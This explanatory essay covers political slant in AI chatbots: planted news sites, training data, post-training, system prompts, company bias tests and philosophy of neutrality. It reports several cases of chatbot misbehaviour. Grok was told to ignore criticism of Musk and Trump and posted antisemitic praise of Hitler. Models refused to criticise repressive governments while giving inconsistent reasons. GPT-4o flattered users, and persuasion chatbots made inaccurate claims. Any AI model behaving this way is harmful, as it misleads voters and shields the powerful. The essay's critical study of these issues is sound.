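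Some websites exist mainly to be found by chatbots. One is the Ballot Brief, which a single person runs with the help of AI. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in the Post's second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. A chatbot's sources can therefore change within a single campaign. The site may have risen in the search results, or Anthropic may have changed its search software. Either could change Claude's sources without any change to the model's weights.

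Democratic candidates benefited from a similar tactic. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, NPR, 2026) describes a network of sites of unknown origin. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it listed McCann first and cited the Beacon. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of NPR's test responses, or about half, according to *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Google's products did not promote these sites, so whether a chatbot promotes them depends a lot on how the company's search system selects pages.

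The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a fake video, which it links to Russia. The video appeared on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, and accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct.

Such cases don't show that chatbots are worse than ordinary search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots failed less often than search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates.

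Studies that combine several kinds of failure can seem more alarming. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36 percent contained a factual error, which suggests that more than half failed only because of bias or choice of sources.

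Planted text can also enter a model through training. Lawfare describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. A false claim that a chatbot finds through search may disappear from its answers once the search engine drops the page, but a model trained on the claim may keep repeating it until the company retrains or replaces the model.

### New facts or a new stance?

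Search can also make answers better. Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him and missed his focus on small businesses. After he published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, the chatbots began connecting his background with his policies, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). The answers changed because more information about Lloyd was available, and a citation to his website would show voters the source. The Kalamazoo Beacon influences answers in the same way but hides who is behind it, so readers can't discount it as campaign material.

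A chatbot's answer to a policy question should change when the facts do, but it should not treat the two sides differently without a new fact to justify it. If a court strikes down the photo identification law in the voter's state, the chatbot should mention the ruling. It should not give longer arguments against the law only because the search found three advocacy sites or the user has spent the evening discussing progressive philosophy. The same applies to memory. A chatbot needs to know that the voter lives in Ohio to give the right registration deadline, but the voter's party is no reason to describe the effects of tariffs differently.

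When a chatbot searches the web, it can be hard to tell why its answer changed. In September 2024, Cen and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini, with Google search attached, which candidate voters trusted more on the economy. Until about September 15, it answered that recent polls favoured Harris. Over the next few days, it sometimes repeated this and sometimes said that voters were split. New polls could explain the change, but so could a different selection of search results each day. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to save the pages the chatbot read as well as its answers.

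### What tests through an endpoint miss

An endpoint audit normally leaves out the user's memory and earlier conversations, and often the app's own search. Even without these, the app's system prompt and filters can make its answers differ from the endpoint's. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive prompts, 20 of them about politics, to ChatGPT and Gemini in October 2025, once through an endpoint and once through the web chat. They opened a new conversation for each web prompt and cleared the browser's data, so memory did not affect the answers.

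The researchers then asked the judges which of the two answers was more moderated, meaning more cautious or filtered. The table shows how often, out of 100 prompts, each judge chose the web chat or the endpoint. The other pairs were tied or unclear.

| Judge | Gemini: web chat / endpoint | ChatGPT: web chat / endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
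| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

The evidence does not firmly support Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion that the web chats consistently apply stricter moderation. Two of the researchers rated the answers together and saw a difference in very few pairs, and a split of 6 to 4 or 3 to 1 could easily be due to chance. A separate program trained to recognise moderated text detected more moderation in Gemini's endpoint answers than in its web answers. The researchers also collected only one answer per prompt from each route, so they could not separate the effect of the route from run-to-run variation.

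The table is stronger evidence about AI judges. Claude's verdict on moderation in ChatGPT's answers matched the human verdict for only 14 percent of the prompts. The Princeton audit asked its judges a different question, so this low agreement doesn't invalidate its scores, but it is a good reason to check a sample of them against human ratings.

Answer length, which can be measured without a judge, differed between the routes. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters in the web chat and 1,389 through the endpoint, while Gemini's were longer through the endpoint. The rerun of the Washington Post test without the 30-word limit showed that length can affect political balance. An endpoint test could therefore make ChatGPT look more one-sided than it is in the web chat, even if both use the same model.

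Testing the apps is harder. To keep one day's questions from influencing the next day's answers, Cen and colleagues would have had to create new accounts every day, which they considered too expensive. The Princeton researchers used real accounts because they wanted to measure the influence of earlier chats. But they collected only four days of data, so they can't tell whether that influence is growing.

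## Who or what sets a chatbot's political slant?

Most models lean somewhat left even when they answer without memory, search results or earlier messages. The lean can come from the text a model was trained on, its post-training or its system prompt. Researchers have changed each of these separately and found that each can shift a model's political answers. Companies choose some of these effects and cause others by accident, and the answers alone are rarely enough to tell which are which.

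### Left-leaning text in the training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones at every stage of the training data for three open models. They had AI models label each document in large samples as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
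|---|---|---|---|
| Four pre-training datasets | 3.1–4.5% | 1.4–2.2% | 1.7–2.6 |
| Example answers for fine-tuning | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

The post-training data contain less politics, but what they contain is more lopsided.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the texts with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. But the four pre-training datasets correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The correlation therefore can't show that a particular dataset caused a model's views.

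Changing the training text is a better test. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) further trained two sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen3, one copy of each on Wikipedia articles and another on articles about the same 52,304 subjects from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Simulated left-wing and right-wing users then argued with each copy about statements from the Political Compass test, and AI judges recorded how often the model accepted their arguments.

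After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' arguments. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted them 1.2 points less often. In the larger model, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 0.1. Elbouanani and colleagues say the smaller model's preference reversed, but 1.2 points is so close to zero that "disappeared" is a safer description.

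This is good evidence that political text can change a model's behaviour. It doesn't show how much Wikipedia contributes to an ordinary chatbot, because the researchers added the articles to a model that had already learned from far more text. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), however, reports that fine-tuning changed models' quiz scores, but that it made no distinct difference whether the text was political. The results may conflict because a quiz and a debate measure different things.

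### What post-training adds

Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by comparing a base model, which has only had pre-training, with the chat model made from it. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) made this comparison for seven open model families. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles so that a model that always sided with the defender would not appear to favour either country.

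The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, with an average score equivalent to choosing China 46 percent of the time. After post-training, that figure was 95 percent. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the answers in the direction one might guess from the developer's home country. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. But a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China.

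The paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports. Base models are poor at answering questions, so they may have preferences that this test doesn't detect, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. On policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of one model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, but less strongly. A model could plausibly get its views on welfare from pre-training and its views on China from post-training.

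*Value Drifts* found that supervised fine-tuning affects a model's stances more than other training stages do, and sets them early. The researchers trained the same small Llama model on two popular sets of example answers and repeatedly asked it about immigration during the training. With WildChat, which consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 and was already near its peak after 9 percent of the training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, but the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

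The difference matches the training examples. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat texts were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca texts supported whatever the question was about. Developers use both sets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them about immigration. A company could therefore give its chatbot a political position by choosing a dataset for reasons unrelated to politics.

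Later training on preferences usually changed these positions little, according to *Value Drifts*. In popular datasets, the preferred and rejected answers tend to take the same position and differ in style or length, so the model learns little about which position to take. (There were exceptions. One method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.)

Developers can also use post-training to reduce slant. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matching requests about opposed subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. One score measures whether the two answers use similar framing and tone, and another measures how helpful they are. Both scores are needed because a model that hedges about everything can be consistent without being helpful.

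In training, they therefore multiplied a reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. Suppose an evasive answer scores 1.0 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a substantive answer with a slight tilt scores 0.8 for balance and 0.9 for helpfulness. The evasive answer gets a total reward of 0.10 and the substantive one 0.72, so the model gets little reward for avoiding the question.

| Model | Consistent framing | Helpfulness |
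|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

About 1,000 training prompts were enough to produce this improvement in Qwen. The comparison with the other models is less fair, because Phan and colleagues used the same list of manipulation techniques to train Qwen and to test all the models. GPT-5.5 also judged the answers, including its own, though the ranking stayed the same with other judges.

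A model that gives balanced answers may still contain partisan associations. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed the internal calculations of a base model and its post-trained version in a partisan direction. The base model's text became partisan, but the post-trained model's stayed balanced. The researchers also report that an internal partisan score moved equally in both models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their formula guarantees the same shift whatever the model writes.

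### Does training for truth push models to the left?

In reinforcement learning, the scores often come from a separate program called a reward model, and any slant in those scores can pass into the chatbot. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

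These reward models had learned from people's preferences, so the slant might have come from those people. The researchers therefore trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of material such as science questions and everyday facts. They removed the few political examples they found. Of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets, 11 leaned left. Larger models usually leaned further left.

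The lean varied by topic. The new models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions but favoured the right on taxation and the death penalty. Disputes on these topics are partly about values, which a set of science questions can't settle, so it is hard to explain the results by saying that the models had simply learned which side was right.

Fulay and colleagues checked whether the wording of the true and false statements could explain the lean. It probably did for one dataset, but not for the other three. The lean could also have arisen because GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. The researchers did not determine the cause.

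Metaxa and Engler cite this research as a sign that making models "unbiased" could make them less truthful. The experiments give this claim only limited support because they used small reward models rather than finished chatbots. But they do show that a developer aiming for accuracy can unintentionally produce a model with a political lean.

### How much can an instruction change?

A system prompt can reduce a slant that comes from training but may not remove it. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its preference for China fell by 56 percent on the question of who had acted more justifiably, but by only 36 percent on the question of who had acted less justifiably.

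Prompts can also add slant. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single biased prompt cut the average political neutrality score of small models' summaries from 4.24 to 2.14 out of 5, even though the models had a transcript to work from.

### Grok's changing instructions

Grok is the best-known case of instructions that changed a chatbot's political answers. In 2025, xAI had to explain several changes to them.

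| Date | Instruction | What followed | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | Users found the instruction in Grok's output | An employee added it without approval |
| May 14 | Give a specific response on a political topic | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts | Someone made an unauthorised change |
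| Early July | Don't avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | xAI removed the line on July 8, after Grok's antisemitic posts | xAI blamed the posts on a separate update |
| July 7–8 | Be blunt, don't fear offending people and match the tone of the post | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | An update reactivated old instructions for 16 hours |

The employee added the February instruction deliberately, but xAI reversed it and said it had not approved it. After the May incident, xAI said the change had broken its internal rules. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on changes to them and monitor the chatbot around the clock. It did not name the person responsible, and outsiders can't verify that the change was unauthorised.

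The July incident was probably a side effect of deliberate choices. xAI had chosen to make Grok less cautious about politically incorrect claims, but there is no evidence that it wanted Grok to praise Hitler. According to the company, the reactivated instructions made Grok copy the tone and views of the extremist posts it replied to, and the underlying model was not at fault. That is plausible, because an instruction to match a post's tone gives bad results when the post is hateful. But xAI did not publish a test that separated the effect of the reactivated instructions from that of the line about politically incorrect claims.

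That same month, Musk promised to fix Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilization, which was clearly a deliberate intervention. Brookings attributes Grok's political changes mainly to fine-tuning, but a new instruction in its prompt is at least as likely to explain this one, because the answer changed by the next day and a company can rewrite a prompt in minutes.

Outside measurements can't show how much each change mattered. The New York Times comparison of Grok's May and July versions found a shift to the right, but xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in July as well as changing the instructions. The quizzes that Brookings gave Grok later in 2025 are likewise evidence that its political slant changed, but they can't show whether any one instruction caused the change.

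### What the companies aim for

Anthropic aims for even-handedness. OpenAI says ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and pursues this mainly through objectivity. Meta has said it wants its Llama models to understand and explain both sides of a contentious issue. Google restricted Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and has more recently given both sides, as Metaxa and Engler describe. Musk presents Grok as putting truth first.

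These aims can require different answers. Suppose the voter from the earlier example asks whether photo identification laws prevent fraud. A chatbot meant to be objective should report what studies have found, whichever party that helps. One meant to present both sides might give each party's argument the same space, even if the evidence for one is much weaker.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a test that reflects the company's own aim. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair ask for the same kind of help but take opposing political sides, such as requests for essays arguing for each party's approach to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally good, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

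| Model | Even-handed pairs in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic's own models did not come first, so the grader can't have favoured them very strongly. The choice of measure still matters, because a model could write equally good essays on opposing sides when requested and still lean left when asked a plain question.

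OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) examines single answers instead of pairs. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An OpenAI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias. Besides lopsided coverage and the other faults described earlier, the scoring also covered unjustified refusals and dismissal of the user's view. OpenAI reported the 30 percent improvement with GPT-5 and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias.

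That low figure counts all answers, including recipes and computer code. If 1 percent of the answers were political, a rate of 0.01 percent overall would mean bias in up to 1 percent of the political ones. OpenAI also found that strongly worded liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

Both companies wrote the questions, defined bias and used their own model as the judge. Brookings criticises their tests as opaque and notes that outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's work. The criticism applies less to Anthropic, which released its test for anyone to run. Models can also score much lower on independent tests. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 38 percent for consistent framing on one. That test looks for subtle differences in emphasis and uses different prompts, so its scores are not comparable with either company's results.

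### Refusals to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a pattern of chatbots protecting repressive governments from criticism, which none of the stated aims would lead anyone to expect. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 percent of those about countries that restrict it.

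Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other models claimed to have a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles. The requests came from Australia, and most of the servers were in the United States, so the models were not applying the law where the user lived.

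As the Oversight Board warns, these explanations are poor evidence of the cause. Training text about Thailand may link criticism of the king with prosecution. Post-training may have taught models to avoid helping with anything that could endanger people, and a protest flyer is more dangerous in a country that jails protesters. A company may also have deliberately added a restriction. Any of these could produce the gap between 14 and 34 percent, and the Board says it can't determine which did.

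A more controlled experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, narrows the possible explanations for Chinese models' political slant. The researchers sent models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse requests about China than requests about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government peacefully.

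General caution about politics can't explain why the country's name makes such a difference. The pattern fits China's censorship, which research has found targets collective action more than criticism. Chinese law also requires companies to restrict politically sensitive output. But Liu and colleagues don't claim to know whether the restrictions come from training data, post-training or some other choice by the developers. A company could find out by sending the same requests to versions saved at each stage of training, with its filters on and then off.

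## Is a chatbot a neutral tool?

Most philosophers of technology reject the view that tools are morally neutral. Many people hold this view because a person can use the same knife to peel an orange or to commit murder. If chatbots are neutral in the same way, a slanted answer is the fault of the company that trained the model or the user who asked the question, not of the software. But philosophers developed their objections with bridges and benches in mind, which, unlike chatbots, can't be changed overnight, so both the view and the objections need testing on a chatbot.

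### The case that tools have no values

Joseph Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, gives the best-developed defence of neutral tools. He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. Values therefore belong to the people who make and use things. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs the argument before rejecting it:

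1. If an object contains values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify them by examining the object.
2. Nobody can identify values that way.
3. So objects contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt illustrates the second step with the plans for a road bridge. The plans give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in them shows that one number reflects somebody's values and the other is only engineering. People also read different values into the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players may see it as a step towards a professional career.

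A built object is value-laden in the "trivial sense" that people have to make decisions to build it, and decisions involve values. An engineer who picks a cheaper way to cast a ceiling has weighed cost against safety. For Pitt, calling the ceiling value-laden adds nothing to this description of the engineer's decision.

The argument that tools are neutral seems to fit chatbots well. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can identify any single number as left-wing. An answer that looks left-wing to Americans may look centrist to Swedes.

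But Pitt's argument protects companies less than they might hope, because he wants to keep the blame on people. "You can't blame the machine," he writes. The person who fires a gun is to blame for the shooting. A chatbot user, however, may only ask whether the state should require photo identification at the polls, and the company's training and instructions determine most of the answer. Even if only people have values, the values behind a slanted answer come mostly from people other than the user.

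### Winner's bridges and Miller's test

Pitt's bridge example comes from Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). According to Winner, the New York planner Robert Moses designed low overpasses on Long Island so that buses could not pass under them. This kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches, regardless of what drivers or passengers intended. Other scholars dispute the story, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument.

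Winner allowed that a particular object can be political even if its type is not. Most overpasses exclude nobody. Likewise, a particular chatbot can favour a party even if language models in general do not. In February 2025, an instruction made Grok ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This closely resembles a low overpass, because it restricted what users could learn, whatever they wanted the chatbot for, and few of them could have known it was there.

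Miller disputes both of Pitt's premises. Values can have an effect without being visible, and they are often more effective when nobody notices them. For example, dividers on city benches stop homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by see only a bench. Investigators can still find the values by asking why a feature exists. Miller proposes that an object embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The table applies this test to the benches and to three chatbot cases.

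| Feature | Effect | Other reasonable justification? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench dividers | Stop people from sleeping there | Hardly any | Embodies a value |
| Grok's February 2025 instruction | Shields two men from criticism | Hardly any | Embodies a value |
| Rewarding a model for balanced answers | Makes it more even-handed | Hardly any | Embodies a value |
| Fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples | Teaches a model to follow instructions, and makes it more supportive of immigration | Yes, following instructions | No verdict |

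The reward for balance meets the test for embodying a value as easily as Grok's instruction does, so a chatbot can embody a value without having a political slant.

The Alpaca case is harder. Miller's test can show that an object embodies a value but can't show that it doesn't, so it can't settle whether an accidental slant counts as a value. Such slants may account for much of the left lean in today's models. Miller discusses accidents separately, using the example of a camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. He argues that the failure revealed what its makers had assumed about their customers. A developer who never checked how a training set affected answers about immigration has made a similar mistake, though calling an oversight a value stretches the meaning of the word.

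It is easier to point to the value in a chatbot, as Pitt demands, than in a bridge. Miller cites design documents that list values such as gender equity, but he concedes that the documents only help people identify the values and that the values don't reside in them. A system prompt is part of the running product, and its aim may be written in plain English. Auditors can sometimes find less obvious causes of bias too. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* describes an audit of X's "Explain this post" feature that found a pro-life bias in Grok's output about abortion and traced it to specific design choices.

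Pitt could reply that an instruction records an employee's preferences but has no preferences of its own. That is true, but the remaining disagreement is mostly about what "have" means, since both sides can accept that someone's preferences shaped the answer.

### What drift adds

Miller's answer to the charge of triviality depends on objects lasting a long time. Moses's overpasses went on blocking buses long after most Americans had turned against segregation. Values in a chatbot need not last at all. In July 2025, xAI deleted Grok's line about politically incorrect claims within days of adding it. (An open-weight model on someone's own computer is more like a bridge, because its developer can't alter that copy.)

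Drift therefore weakens Miller's argument, but it also suggests a different reply to Pitt. The provider of a hosted chatbot can change it between one question and the next, whereas a hammer stays as it was sold and its maker has no further part in how the owner uses it. Someone who chose a chatbot in March because its answers seemed fair may be using a different one in April, under the same name and with no notice. If the company changes its political views, gets a new owner or gives in to a government, the effects can reach every user at once. The makers of hammers and ceilings have no such continuing control, so the point goes beyond the trivial sense in which every product reflects somebody's decisions.

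Drift can make a chatbot unreliable without making it partisan. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic's routing fault made some of Claude's answers worse without any sign that they favoured a party. Evidence of drift shows at most that a provider can intervene in the political answers its users get. To show slant, researchers have to compare how the chatbot treats opposing views, and to show intent they need something like a leaked instruction or an admission.

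### Why full political neutrality is out of reach

Even a company that doesn't want to influence anyone's politics has to decide how its chatbot should answer political questions. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no such decision can be fully neutral, if neutrality means favouring no political viewpoint over another. Moderate views are political positions too, and refusing to answer favours whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality itself rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. It is also impossible to confirm that a model is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

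Technical obstacles also make it hard for a chatbot to be neutral. Models learn from text and ratings that people produce, and people have biases. Models also pick words partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a lopsided answer.

These arguments vary in strength. An answer that sets out both sides of a dispute doesn't have to recommend the midpoint, so the argument about moderates applies mainly to chatbots that give opinions. Declining to discuss an issue does have consequences, but which side benefits depends on the case. A chatbot that won't discuss photo identification leaves the law as it is, which suits supporters of the requirement in states that have it and opponents in states that don't. Neutrality is hard to confirm, which is a reason to distrust any company that claims to have achieved it, but that doesn't mean all answers are equally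 slanted.

Fisher and colleagues accept this last point. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | The user learns nothing |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts but no direct answer | The user may be confused or frustrated |
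| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| One chatbot | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users alike | No tailoring, even where it would help |
| One chatbot | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own politics | It may reinforce what users already believe |
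| One chatbot | System transparency | Publishing the chatbot's known biases | The biases remain |
| All chatbots | Neutrality through diversity | Offering many chatbots with different slants | Users may get contradictory answers |

No chatbot can do all of this at once. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as:

M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L)

M(x|K) is the chatbot's answer to question x when it has background information K about the user, and M(x|L) is its answer when it has different information, L. Uniform neutrality requires the two answers to be about the same. Reflective neutrality requires them to differ whenever K describes a Democrat and L a Republican. Both could reasonably be called neutral, because uniform neutrality treats users equally and reflective neutrality doesn't impose the company's politics on them. In the Princeton test, turning memory on moved ChatGPT's answers slightly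 towards the user's party, a small step from uniform to reflective neutrality.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose the voter asks, "Should my state require photo identification at the polls?" Suppose also, for illustration, that 80 percent of the state's residents favour the requirement, and that good studies have found almost no voter impersonation and almost no effect of such laws on turnout.

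| Approach | Answer |
|---|---|
| Refusing | The chatbot gives no opinion or arguments, only a link to the election office |
| Giving both sides | It gives equal space to preventing fraud and to keeping voting easy |
| Matching public opinion | It supports the requirement, or devotes four-fifths of the answer to arguments in favour |
| Following the evidence | It explains that the law would prevent little fraud and deter few voters |

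Refusing to answer is easy to apply evenly, but it conflicts with every approach that tries to inform the voter. It is neutral only if the chatbot refuses both sides. A chatbot that won't argue for photo identification but will argue against it is slanted, even if each refusal looks cautious.

In this example, giving both sides conflicts with following the evidence, because each main argument rests on a fear that the studies don't support. Two equal paragraphs would leave the voter thinking that both dangers are serious. Fisher and colleagues call this problem "both-sidesism". They also warn that the quality of available information may differ between political viewpoints, so a chatbot that always treats them equally may have to include misinformation.

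Evidence alone can't settle the question, however. Two voters may accept the studies and still disagree, because one thinks public confidence in elections is worth a small inconvenience and the other doesn't. A chatbot that went straight from the studies to a recommendation would be presenting its maker's priorities as facts.

Matching public opinion differs from the other kinds of neutrality. A chatbot that does this can defer to the majority on values, but the majority may be wrong about facts, such as how common fraud is. It would also give opposite recommendations on either side of a state border if the majorities differed. Its answers would have to drift, changing whenever the polls did. A critic who saw such a change could not tell from the answers alone whether the company had followed the public or tried to lead it.

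The most defensible approach is probably to split the question, reporting the evidence on fraud and turnout and then giving both sides of what remains. Fisher and colleagues suggest something similar, with a decision tree in which the chatbot answers "Where can I vote?" directly but gives several viewpoints on matters of opinion. Someone still has to classify the questions, and they acknowledge that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is difficult because people may classify it differently.

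Their own experiment shows how much depends on the sorting. They asked models about statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided in advance that these called for a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 69 percent of the time, which therefore counted as excessive caution. On ordinary political opinions the same behaviour was the goal, and GPT-4o achieved it in 99 percent of its answers. (GPT-4o also did the classifying, and a human check of a small sample reached only 75 percent agreement.)

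There is a good case for balance where a dispute really is about values. Balance respects people's right to make up their own minds, and it reflects that reasonable people disagree and nobody can be sure which view is best. It also limits the damage if the company is mistaken, because users still see the other side.

It is less clear whether users want balance. In the Stanford and Dartmouth survey, Americans found a model's answers less slanted when it had been told to be neutral, which suggests that people can recognise balance. But Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. A company that trained its chatbot on users' ratings might therefore make it flattering instead of balanced, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

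### Does slant change people's minds?

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a gun is not a mere instrument because it turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller is sympathetic but points out that people's experience varies. His rifle felt like "a heavy broomstick" during his roughly three years of military service. With chatbots, researchers can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation instead of relying on such impressions.

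In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about two to three points on a 100-point scale. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows how many more people intended to vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the opponent's.

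| Election | Candidate | Difference in voting intention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences overstate one chatbot's effect, because the opposing chatbot moved people in the other direction. Measured against people's intentions before the conversation, the American gains were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one point, so the chatbots had a larger effect, though not by a huge margin in the United States.

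Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect came from factual claims. When the researchers told the Canadian chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its before-and-after gain for Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. Some of the claims were inaccurate, and the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In the American experiment, the published regression implies an accuracy gap of about 35 points on a 100-point scale in the first message and about nine points in the last.

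Some of that gap may reflect how the AI fact-checker scored the messages. It gave one passage about Trump's education policy 20 out of 100 partly for being one-sided, which is not the same as being false. But it also penalised some praise of Harris on similar grounds, and its ratings of news articles agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The gap is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. The gap also illustrates a problem with equal treatment, since giving models the same task for both candidates did not produce equally accurate answers.

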